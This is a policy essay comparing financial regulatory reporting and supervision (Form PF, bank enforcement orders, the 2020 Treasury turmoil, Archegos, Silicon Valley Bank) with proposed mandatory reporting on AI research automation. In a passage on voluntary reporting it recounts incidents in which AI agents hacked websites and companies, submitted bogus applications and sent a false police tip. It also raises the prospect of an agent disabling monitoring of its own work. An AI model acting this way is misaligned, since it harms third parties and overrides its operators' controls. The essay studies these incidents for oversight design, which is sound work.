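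Even when data is public, people may not pay attention to it. New York Fed economists writing in Liberty Street Economics (2025) note that public data revealed serious weaknesses at banks from early 2022. Stock investors became sensitive to those risks only after the bank run of March 2023, and only at fewer than a third of publicly traded banks. They seem to have reacted mostly to which banks were in the news. Specialists who study AI full-time might do better than investors who follow thousands of companies, but companies can't count on the public to read a long table of computing figures.

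### How regulators behaved once their orders became public

Publication can also change what officials do. Before 1989, US bank regulators generally kept enforcement orders secret. The FDIC proposed publishing them in 1985, after a large bank failed, but banks warned that this would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the idea, and the proposal stalled. In 1989, after a wave of failures among savings institutions, Congress required publication.

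*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares regulators' behavior before and after the law changed. To do this, Kleymenova and Tomy first had to find orders that had been secret. When a regulator ended an old order after 1989, it had to publish a notice with the bank's name and the date of the original order, so they could identify many orders from the late 1980s. An early draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), explains that this method misses any order that regulators both issued and ended before the law changed. To limit the problem, they went back only four years, since orders typically last two to four.

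They found that regulators issued more orders after the change, stepped in sooner, and relied more on signs of trouble that the public could also see. Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, gives these figures from a 2020 draft:

| Measure | Change after orders became public |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of an order for a bank with many bad loans (75th percentile), relative to one with few (25th percentile) | Up from 1.48 times to 1.75 times |
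| Average length of an order | 46% longer |
| Education needed to understand an order | 5.5 more years |
| Orders in counties with more newspapers per person | 40% more likely, and 31% faster |
| Failure of banks under an order | 36–45% more likely, and nearly nine months sooner |

The numbers vary between drafts. In the 2019 version, for example, regulators were five times more likely to issue an order after the change. That figure may be too high, because the method undercounts earlier orders. The savings crisis could also have made regulators stricter, whether or not their orders were public. But the crisis alone wouldn't easily explain why regulators changed most in places with more newspapers to report on them. The 2021 version also still found the effects after testing for the crisis and other likely explanations.

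The results for banks were mixed. In the 2019 draft, total deposits fell by 3.2 to 7 percent at banks with public orders, relative to banks with secret ones. Deposits too large for federal insurance also fell sharply. Kleymenova and Tomy's follow-up, *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, found that the withdrawn money mostly went to neighboring banks and came back in the years after the order ended. Banks under public orders improved their capital and the quality of their loans, but failed sooner. Earlier failure is good if these banks would have kept losing money until they failed anyway, but bad if some could have recovered.

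#### What this implies for an AI regulator

The findings about officials probably carry over to AI better than those about depositors, because officials in any field care about their reputations. An AI regulator that had to publish its orders might act sooner. It might also write longer, more defensive documents and concentrate on problems that journalists could see, such as a badly behaved public model. That focus would be a serious drawback if the first signs of trouble were in confidential figures on internal research.

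The Minneapolis Fed's *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA* notes that the 1989 law made public only regulators' final decisions, not the findings behind them. The study is therefore good evidence for publishing orders against AI companies, which ARI could add to its plan without making any company's filings public. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if companies had to publish their own automation figures.

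### Could publication cause something like a bank run?

Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, conclude that publishing stress test results is beneficial overall because it makes the financial system more stable, even though it can cause problems at individual banks. Their review of the economic theory identifies four ways in which publishing accurate information about banks can do harm.

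#### Lost insurance

Banks protect one another against bad luck by lending to each other. Publishing accurate test results can leave them worse off by preventing this. Suppose two banks each need $90 million to survive. One will end the year with $120 million and the other with $80 million, but nobody knows which. They can agree in advance to share the money equally, leaving each with $100 million. If a published test reveals which bank will be short before they agree, the richer bank has no reason to share, and the poorer one fails.

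AI companies don't insure one another in this way, but they might one day agree to slow down together. Such an agreement could be easier to reach while each company thought it might be behind. If published speedups showed who was ahead, the leader might refuse. But once they had agreed, companies would want proof that the others were complying, and figures on automation could help provide it. The best time to publish might therefore be after they had signed.

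#### Gaming the figures

Bank managers may make short-sighted decisions to look good in a published test. An AI company could do the same by telling staff to approve agents' work quickly, which would raise its human review rate but make the reviews worse. Confidential filing also creates some of this temptation, but a company that publishes its data has customers and investors to impress as well as the regulator. Goldstein and Sapra recommend that the Federal Reserve keep its test models secret so that banks can't study for the test, while publishing enough detail about each bank's risks for investors to spot cheating, according to Chicago Booth's *Bank Stress Tests*. An AI regulator could similarly publish review rates but keep secret how its examiners chose which reviews to inspect.

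#### Less research by outsiders

If the government publishes its findings, traders have less reason to investigate banks themselves. Share prices then contain less independent information, so supervisors learn less from them. This problem matters less for AI, because share prices are a poor guide to what happens inside a research department. Outside groups such as Epoch AI would probably do better work with more data from companies.

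Secrecy also has drawbacks in these theories. In *Disclosure of stress test results*, Berlin finds that a regulator has to be more lenient with banks to get them to report truthfully in confidence, and that this raises the cost of their uninsured borrowing. An AI regulator might have to be similarly lenient with companies, and the public would bear the risk without knowing about it.

#### Runs and races

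In a bank run, each depositor withdraws money partly because they expect others to. Public news is dangerous because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Depositors may therefore give it more weight than their own knowledge of the bank, which can cause a sound bank to fail.

The nearest counterpart to a bank run in AI would be a race. A company that learned its rivals were accelerating might cut back on human review to keep up, and its faster progress would then put pressure on the others. Companies might do this even if they would all prefer that everyone stay careful, because none would want to be the only careful one. A race would probably unfold more slowly than a bank run because companies need months to build more computing capacity, although they could relax their reviews overnight. Officials would have more time to respond, but they have nothing like deposit insurance or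 emergency loans to calm the companies.

Keeping the figures secret might not prevent a race, because companies already hear a good deal about one another's plans. Fist and colleagues note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI might be only a year or two from building its next generation on its own. Executives have reasons to exaggerate to investors and recruits. If rivals believe exaggerated claims, audited figures showing slower progress could reduce the pressure to cut corners, though figures showing that the claims were accurate or too modest would increase it.

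## The case against a mandatory government filing

Opponents of a mandatory filing think officials would learn too little from it to justify the cost. The hedge fund industry makes this argument in the most detail, because its members have filed Form PF for more than a decade.

### The industry's complaint about Form PF

The Managed Funds Association's *Recommendations for Revamping Form PF* (2025) is a letter to SEC and CFTC officials from a trade group of more than 180 fund managers. The association complains that the agencies' recent amendments almost doubled the form's size and pulled it away from its main purpose of helping FSOC watch for risks to the financial system. It thinks the agencies now use a second purpose, protecting investors, to justify collecting information about the industry in general. It considers this unnecessary because most private fund investors are sophisticated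 and the SEC can already demand an adviser's records when it has a specific concern.

The law made this expansion easy because it lets the SEC add any item it considers necessary to protect investors or assess systemic risk. ARI's quarterly filing could also expand, since the regulator would set the detailed measurement rules, although Congress would have to reconsider the whole system after nine years.

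#### What the form costs

Much of the association's cost evidence concerns a requirement to report separately on related funds, such as a master fund and the feeder funds that invest through it. One large adviser estimated that it would have to report on five times as many funds and supply about 700 data points for each instead of about 70, a 50-fold increase in total. The association says the extra reporting sometimes costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that the agencies' 2024 analysis ignored what advisers pay outside vendors. Advisers pass some of these costs on to investors, including pension funds and university endowments. The agencies acknowledged in 2024 that investors would pay any costs advisers didn't absorb.

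This evidence is weak. The adviser is unnamed, the trade group had an incentive to pick an extreme case, and the estimate is a forecast, because no adviser has yet had to file the 2024 version of the form. The cost to each investor may also be small. Suppose the adviser with $8 billion in hedge fund assets manages $2 billion of investors' own money and spends $400,000 a year on the form. If it passed on the whole cost, someone with $100,000 in its funds would pay $20 a year.

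The association's better argument is about usefulness, since even $20 is wasted if nobody uses the answers. Advisers manage risk across a whole group of related funds and often keep the group's spare cash in the master fund. A report on a feeder fund alone could therefore make the feeder look short of cash when it isn't. Advisers must also buy data they don't otherwise use, such as industry codes for foreign businesses, and try to work out what they own indirectly through funds that other firms manage.

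The association also doubts that most filers could endanger the financial system. It cites Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund that lost more than $5 billion and collapsed in 2006 without much effect on wider markets. But a fund's borrowing can matter more than the amount its investors put in. Long-Term Capital Management had less than $5 billion of investors' money at the start of 1998, but it had borrowed so much that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for its lenders to rescue it that September. Even the highest threshold under discussion would have covered Long-Term Capital, which had over $100 billion in assets.

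#### What the agencies offered

The association wanted the agencies to raise the threshold for a large hedge fund adviser from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. Four months later, the agencies proposed $10 billion. On other points, they proposed less than the association wanted. It wanted large advisers to file twice a year and stop supplying monthly figures, but the agencies would keep quarterly filing and drop only some of the monthly detail. It also wanted advisers to be allowed to report related funds together, but the agencies would allow this only for certain feeder funds.

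SEC chairman Paul Atkins gave much the same reasons as the industry. In the SEC's announcement, he said the earlier amendments distracted advisers from investing, "often without a commensurate benefit to regulators' use of the collected data". Hester Peirce, whom the Managed Funds Association quotes, said in 2025 that it had never been clear how useful the data were to FSOC.

These are serious admissions from people who can see the filings, but they aren't conclusive, because a different majority of commissioners with access to the same filings chose to lengthen the form in 2024.

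#### The reply from defenders of the longer form

Supporters of the 2024 amendments wanted separate reports because a total can hide where the risk is. Suppose two feeder funds each have $500 million from investors, and one of them borrows another $500 million. A combined report would show $1.5 billion in assets and leverage of 1.5, even though one fund has leverage of 2 and the other has none of the debt. Officials can calculate the total from separate reports, but they can't work out each fund's figures from the total alone. The agencies also argued that officials would struggle to compare advisers if some reported their funds together and others reported them separately.

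Both sides have a point, since some figures make sense only for the whole group and others only for each fund. The April 2026 proposal is a reasonable compromise because it would end separate reports only where they add almost nothing.

The deeper disagreement is over whether regulators must show that data will be useful before they require it. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, complained in 2024 that the agencies often claimed only that new data "may" help them assess risk. Defenders can answer that regulators can't know what they will learn from data until they collect it, and that its value may not be clear until a crisis. On that view, Caroline Crenshaw was right to object to the delays, because nobody can judge the new questions until advisers have answered them.

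### The AI reporting duty of 2023

The cost of filing is a weaker objection for AI. ARI's plan covers only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training models, so a filing that cost $1 million would add at most 1 percent to that spending. Opponents have more reason to worry that officials would ask for the wrong things, expand the form or misuse what they learned. The US government's one attempt at a mandatory AI filing ended too soon to settle whether those worries are justified.

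President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

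In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. A company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or planned one within six months. Buying or building a large enough cluster would also trigger the requirement. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The Defense Production Act generally required officials to keep the answers confidential, so this would have been regulator-only reporting.

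President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. In a second order three days later, he described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and told agencies to review what they had done under the Biden order. Commerce never finalized the rule.

Neither the order nor the proposed rule specifically required companies to report how much of their research was done by AI, so the revocation didn't cut off a supply of that data. It does show that a reporting duty is fragile when it rests on one president's order. Form PF has survived several changes of administration partly because Congress wrote it into law. Congress also requires the SEC to report every year on how it uses Form PF, whereas the Biden order didn't require Commerce to explain publicly how it had used companies' answers. Supporters of the AI duty therefore had little evidence of its usefulness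 to cite when a new administration decided it wasn't worth keeping.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order lets companies give national security agencies early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, but the agencies can't block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

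*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The original text set no dates, but the companies agreed to some when they met officials on December 3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
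| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop them from accessing systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
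| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the other layers | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

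#### What the government would learn

The accord doesn't commit companies to give the government any data on research automation. The auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's board. The accord's examples of risks to monitor include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, but not automated research. A company could decide to monitor automated research too, but wouldn't have to tell officials what it found.

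The task force that oversees the accord also seems unlikely to fill the gap soon. It has commissioned a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The last area might include research automation, but the task force didn't name it. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). The task force discussed no new laws or regulations at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

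The nearest thing to automation data would come from voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance covers incidents in which an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near-misses and provides channels for reporting both to the government. An agent that disabled the monitoring of its own research work would probably qualify, so officials could hear about some of the subversion incidents that Chan and colleagues want companies to track. They still wouldn't learn what share of the research was being done by agents.

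An industry body might eventually collect that figure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expects the administration to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organization. Nguyen thinks companies choosing their own safety measures would probably include one for whether AI can develop itself automatically. The model would be FINRA, the private body that runs the Form PF filing system. But FINRA can discipline brokers because the law backs it, and an AI body without that backing would depend on its members to cooperate voluntarily.

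#### How well voluntary reporting has worked

Recent incidents give some idea of how much AI companies will tell officials without a legal duty. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Anthropic, however, told the government on its own initiative that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

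A legal duty to report wouldn't have fixed every delay. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic didn't detect the mistake until late September, and the police heard about it in early October, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. Existing laws haven't guaranteed good reports either. Fischer and Presta think none of the known breakouts clearly met the definition of a reportable incident in California, New York or Illinois, whose law starts in 2027. In Europe, OpenAI reported an incident in which its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but officials judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

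These cases weaken the argument for relying on goodwill, though they also suggest that a badly drafted mandate could achieve little. Hoefer also points out that a candid voluntary report of what failed and when engineers knew could help someone sue or prosecute the company. The accord doesn't remove that risk, but a law like the one behind Form PF could at least stop litigants from getting the government's copy. Toner and colleagues worried that a mandate would give lawyers more control over what officials hear, but lawyers may be just as cautious about a voluntary report with no legal protection.

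### What would prove that a filing is worth its cost

The Managed Funds Association doesn't oppose Form PF altogether. It wants the agencies to set a standard for adding or changing questions, and to have staff review every year whether the answers help them assess risk to the financial system. It also wants the agencies to check whether they can get the information elsewhere. If a question requires firms to calculate something in an unfamiliar way, the association wants the agencies to show that the result is meaningful to regulators and that the extra benefit justifies the extra cost.

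Opponents of an AI filing haven't agreed on an equivalent standard, but this one carries over fairly well. For each figure, officials would have to name a decision it could change, explain why a voluntary request wouldn't get it, and later show that they had used it. Computing power by activity would cost relatively little to report, since companies already track it closely. Showing that officials had used it would be harder unless the law or the regulator specified what should happen when agents' share rose sharply.

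As a rough estimate, suppose five developers each spend $2 million a year on the filing and the government spends $20 million a year reading and checking the results, for a total of $30 million. Suppose also that a timely warning would let officials prevent $1 billion in damage, roughly the threshold at which California and New York call an incident catastrophic. The filing would break even if it produced one such warning every 33 years, or had a 3 percent chance of doing so each year.

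Opponents would count a warning as a benefit only if officials wouldn't have received it anyway and could act on it in time. They would also add the cost of any research the rules slowed down and any misuse of the data. Nobody has good estimates of those costs, but they could easily exceed $30 million. Supporters would reply that losing control of AI could do far more than $1 billion in damage, so even a very small chance of a useful warning would be worth paying for.

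A yearly review of usefulness would also undervalue any question designed for emergencies. Regulators might get nothing from a report on failed collateral demands for ten quiet years and then need it badly for one week. A fairer review would include past crises and examine what officials did with the confidential data they had and what they would have done differently with more.

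## What regulators learned and did with confidential data after 2008

Financial regulators have had more than a decade to put confidential data to use. The data can prevent harm only if someone collects the right figures, notices a danger in them, and alerts people with the power to act, and those people act in time. The table shows whether these steps happened in the SEC's checks on fund advisers and in three crises: the disruption of trading in US government bonds in March 2020, the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

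| Case | Did officials have the data? | Did they notice the danger? | Did they escalate it? | Did they act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC checks on fund advisers | Yes | Yes, in some cases | Yes, to examiners and investigators | Unclear, because the SEC gives few details |
| Government bond market, 2020 | Partly, and some of it came late | Unclear | Unclear | No, although the Federal Reserve limited the damage |
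| Archegos, 2021 | No | No | No | No |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Yes | Only some of it | Yes, but slowly | No |

### How the SEC uses Form PF

The SEC's clearest results involve misconduct by individual advisers. SEC staff use Form PF to look for hedge fund returns that are out of line with benchmarks. For example, a fund might say it invests in the shares of small companies but report a gain of about 1 percent every month, even when those shares fall by 10 percent. Its managers might be unusually good, or they might be making up the returns. According to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Data* (2015), this screening has uncovered fraudulent or improper conduct.

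Examiners also compare an adviser's Form PF with its marketing material, offering documents and internal records. If an adviser tells investors that a fund borrows little but tells the SEC that it borrows a lot, examiners ask it to explain and may send a letter listing what it has to fix. The SEC still has trouble getting everyone to file. In December 2024 it settled with seven more advisers that had failed to file annual reports, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

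The data have also helped the SEC write rules. Staff used data on private liquidity funds, which work much like money market funds, when the SEC reformed money market funds in 2014. Their experience with Form PF also shaped a form on which mutual funds report their holdings. More recently, staff have used the data to track hedge funds' exposure to leveraged loans (loans to companies that already owe a lot), and the SEC has relied on the data to expand Form PF.

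It's hard to tell how much this has achieved. Examinations and investigations are mostly confidential, so the staff's reports to Congress omit the advisers' names, the number of cases, and the amounts investors had already lost. The reports are also the SEC's account of its own work. Ross (2019), in *The SEC's Form PF Data usage*, writes that skeptics who expected the SEC to be unable to handle the data were proved wrong, and that the form is helping to suppress risks to the financial system. But Ross, who worked for a company that provides services to funds, gives no example of a crisis the form prevented.

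Congress wanted the form mainly to help FSOC watch for such crises, but there is less evidence of that use. The SEC gives one recent example, an analysis of short-term investment vehicles that its staff prepared for FSOC. FSOC published part of it in its 2024 annual report and updated it a year later using only the SEC's public totals.

The best-documented results therefore concern investor protection. The Managed Funds Association thinks this purpose has led the agencies to ask for too much. An AI filing might similarly be most useful for spotting a company whose figures are inconsistent, such as one that reports careful human review of its agents' work but employs very few reviewers.

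### The Treasury market in March 2020

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread in March 2020, investors rushed to sell US government bonds (Treasuries) for cash. So many sold at once that the dealers who normally buy from them struggled to keep up, and trading became slow and expensive. Market commentators largely blamed hedge funds abandoning a strategy called the cash-futures basis trade.

#### How the trade works

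The trade exploits a small gap between the price of a Treasury today and its price in a futures contract, which commits two parties to exchange it at a set price on a later date. A fund buys the Treasury and sells a futures contract on it. It borrows most of the purchase price through a repo, a short-term loan secured by the Treasury itself. When the contract comes due, the fund hands over the Treasury, collects the agreed price and repays the loan. Barth and Kahn (2020), in *Basis Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity*, a brief from the Office of Financial Research, give the profit as

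profit = F − P(1 + r)^T

where P is the price today, F is the futures price, r is the yearly interest rate on the repo, and T is the time until delivery in years.

Suppose a Treasury costs $100, the futures price for delivery in three months is $100.60, and the repo rate is 2 percent a year. The fund gains 60 cents on the price difference and pays about 50 cents in interest, so it makes about 10 cents. The trade is worth doing mainly because lenders typically advance about 98 percent of a Treasury's value. The fund then needs only $2 of its own money, and 10 cents on $2 is a return of 5 percent in three months. In principle, a fund with $1 billion could hold $50 billion of Treasuries this way.

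The profit is almost certain if the fund can hold the trade until delivery, but in a panic it may not be able to. Suppose the futures price rises by $1 while the Treasury, which many investors are trying to sell, rises by only 50 cents. The fund has to pay its $1 loss on the futures contract in cash immediately. It can borrow at most about 50 cents more against the Treasury, so it has to find the other 50 cents, which is a quarter of the $2 it started with. A fund with $50 billion of Treasuries would have to find $250 million, perhaps within a day. If it couldn't, it would have to sell Treasuries when there were already too many sellers. Its lenders might also charge more to renew its loans, or refuse. *Hedge Fund Trading and Funding During the March 2020 US Treasury Market* (2021) notes that trades like this perform worst when cash is scarce.

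#### What officials could see

Much of the build-up appeared in Form PF filings. *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings*, a 2021 Federal Reserve study by Banegas, Monin and Petrasek, found that large hedge funds doubled their Treasury positions between early 2018 and February 2020, to $1.45 trillion long and $0.94 trillion short. Fifty funds, fewer than 3 percent of those with detailed filings, held 85 percent of the total.

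The Office of Financial Research had been able to use Form PF filings since 2013, and the Federal Reserve since July 2018. Large advisers have 60 days after each quarter to file, so officials could have had the figures for the end of 2019 by about the end of February 2020, just before the worst of the Treasury selling. By those figures, large hedge funds owned over $1 trillion of Treasuries, 72 percent more than in early 2018. The figures for the first quarter of 2020 weren't due until about the end of May, long after the Federal Reserve had calmed the market by buying huge amounts of Treasuries. Some may have arrived later, because the SEC relaxed filing deadlines during the pandemic.

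Even with better timing, the form wouldn't have separated the figures that mattered most. Advisers reported Treasuries and Treasury derivatives as a single amount, and didn't say what collateral they had used for their repo borrowing. Banegas and colleagues had to estimate the split from other answers on the form. To find funds that were probably doing the basis trade, they looked for a suitable strategy and for matched long and short Treasury positions that rose and fell with the fund's repo borrowing. They estimated that the trade had grown by $400 billion since 2018, about two-thirds of the growth in large hedge funds' Treasury positions.

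By their estimate, large hedge funds' sales of Treasuries in March 2020 exceeded their purchases by $173 billion, which was about 16 percent of what the funds had owned in February. Funds that were likely basis traders accounted for $148 billion of this. The study came out in October 2021, nineteen months after the crisis. Barth and Kahn had published their study in July 2020, but they lacked precise or frequent data on hedge funds' finances and on much of their repo borrowing.

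It isn't clear whether anyone at the agencies had recognized the danger by reading the earlier filings. Officials could see that hedge funds' positions were growing quickly, but they would have needed much of this later analysis to know how many of them depended on the same fragile trade.

An AI filing that gave only a company's total computing power would have a similar flaw, because officials couldn't tell whether an increase came from more automated research or from ordinary growth. Researchers might work it out later from other figures, but perhaps only after AI research had accelerated.

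#### Did hedge funds make the crisis worse?

Barth and Kahn found that the Treasuries most closely connected to the basis trade became more valuable in March 2020. If hedge funds' forced sales had driven the crisis, those Treasuries should have done badly. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *An Overview of the Treasury Basis Trade* also concludes that the evidence doesn't support blaming the trade for worsening the disruption.

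Banegas and colleagues give hedge funds a larger role. They think the funds' sales were probably one important reason dealers ended up with more Treasuries than they could easily handle. But they found that hedge funds' sales in the first quarter of 2020 weren't unusually large compared with those of foreign investors and mutual funds.

The two accounts are closer than they seem. In a later paper, Barth and Kahn suggest that the Federal Reserve's quick intervention may have kept the trade from worsening market conditions. Hedge funds might therefore have done much more damage if the Federal Reserve had waited.

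The filings helped correct a popular explanation of the crisis that had put too much of the blame on hedge funds. Rules that dealt only with hedge funds would have left the market exposed to other large sellers. But the Federal Reserve had to respond to the crisis without the filings that covered it.

#### What changed afterwards

In 2023 the SEC added current reports for large hedge fund advisers, so officials should learn of the worst losses and failed collateral demands within days. That December it adopted a rule requiring many more Treasury trades to go through a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and collects collateral from both, but it has since postponed the deadlines. In 2024 the Office of Financial Research adopted a rule to collect daily data on repos that don't go through a clearing house, one of the gaps Barth and Kahn had identified.

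The 2024 changes to Form PF were also meant to fill gaps, but in August 2026 the agencies postponed the deadline for the fourth time, from October 2026 to July 2027.

Hedge funds are borrowing heavily again. *A Presentation on Hedge Fund Data* (Berg, Karunamuni and Stemp, 2024) uses Form PF to show that large hedge funds' repo borrowing had reached a record $1.8 trillion by late 2023. Almost half of all their borrowing was short-term, and the largest US banks supplied about 53 percent of it. FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) makes the resilience of the Treasury market a priority and sets up a working group to watch it and other markets. It also describes how the market got through a bout of volatility in April 2025 without breaking down. Officials know much more about the danger than they did in 2020, but they haven't stopped hedge funds from building up large debts again.

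### Archegos

Form PF contained nothing about Archegos Capital Management because Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money, in this case that of the trader Bill Hwang. Family offices don't have to register with the SEC as investment advisers, so they don't have to file the form.

Archegos bet on the shares of a few companies through total return swaps. In these swaps, a bank pays its client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank for any loss. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so the client doesn't appear in public records as a large shareholder. By March 2021 Archegos had bets worth about $160 billion, more than four times its own capital. When some of the shares fell late that month, it couldn't meet its banks' demands for collateral. The banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse.

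Each bank could see only its own contracts with Archegos, and the firm misled several of them about the rest. A regulator with filings from either Archegos or all its banks could have added the positions together. In 2010, Congress had called for regulators to collect data on swaps like these, but the SEC's reporting rules didn't take effect until November 2021, eight months after Archegos collapsed.

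Including Archegos in Form PF might not have been enough. Archegos's figures for the end of 2020 would have been due on March 1, less than four weeks before it failed, and its bets grew rapidly in early 2021. Officials would have had to read the filing almost immediately, realize that a few stocks accounted for most of the risk, and persuade the banks to demand more collateral without setting off the collapse.

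AI companies could escape a reporting rule in a similar way. A company that built a very productive system of research agents on another developer's open model might never train a model large enough to make it a covered developer under ARI's plan. A regulator could reduce this risk by also requiring reports from data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power, just as officials would have needed reports from Archegos's banks.

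### Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators could see far more of Silicon Valley Bank than of Archegos. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the state of California visited the bank regularly, rated it every year and could ask for almost any document.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. Between 2019 and 2021 it grew from $71 billion in assets to $211 billion as those customers deposited money they had raised. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, as they did sharply in 2022. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that 94 percent of the bank's deposits had no federal insurance by the end of 2022.

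On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion on March 9 and another $100 billion on March 10, when California closed the bank. Its failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

#### What examiners had found

The examiners had been finding serious problems for well over a year.

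| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings about how the bank would cope with large withdrawals |
| May 2022 | They issue three urgent findings about its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | They lower its overall CAMELS rating from 2 to 3 and soon begin planning an informal enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | They issue a finding about its models of interest rate risk |
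| December 1, 2022 | They warn senior Federal Reserve staff in a memo about its falling deposits and losses on bonds |
| February 14, 2023 | Staff brief the Federal Reserve Board on rising interest rates, referring to the bank |
| March 10, 2023 | The bank fails while the enforcement agreement is still a draft |

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review. One of the bank's directors had told examiners in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

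Supervisors still underestimated the risk from deposits that could leave in a day and from bonds that were losing value. Until 2021 they gave the bank the highest possible rating for liquidity, its ability to pay out cash when customers wanted it. The measure they commonly used treated its deposits as fairly stable, even though most belonged to a small group of technology firms and investors that talked to one another.

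The bank had also exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners saw weaknesses in how it managed that risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. In April 2022, the bank had dealt with one breach of its limits by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their money, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. An AI company could similarly make its risks look smaller by loosening its definition of human review.

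Of the 31 open findings on the list published by the Federal Reserve, 13 concern technology, data or information security, six concern liquidity, and only one concerns interest rate risk. This gives some support to testimony before the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examination had become more like management consulting, and that examiners should concentrate on core financial risks. The inspector general similarly found that examiners of large banks tended to focus on risk management processes, and recommended reminding them to pay close attention to reports from the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff.

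#### Why action was slow

The bank's rapid growth moved it into a group of large banks with stricter supervision in February 2021. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which did most of the federal supervision, began assembling a new team only after the move. It asked for enough staff for a team of 20 but had only 15 people at the end of 2022. The new examiners quickly found weaknesses, and in late 2021 they considered giving the bank's governance a much worse rating. They put off the downgrade, partly because their predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier.

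Examiners in San Francisco had the authority to change ratings, but in practice they sought agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and only the Board's staff could approve enforcement action against a bank that large. Examiners told the review that in the years before the failure, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before criticizing them, though no written policy required either. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an agreement about its technology problems, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

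According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, examiners worried less about poor management at Silicon Valley Bank because earnings were strong and there were no actual losses. In 2022, they could have recommended enforcement action limiting the risks the bank could take while it fixed its problems. According to the review, stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, though it is not certain they would have saved it.

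Defenders of strict supervision can point to the pressure to go easy on banks, while critics such as Bowman can point to examiners' scattered attention. The record supports both explanations. The two problems probably made each other worse, because an examiner who has to prove every criticism will find it easier to document a missing technology policy than to show that depositors might panic.

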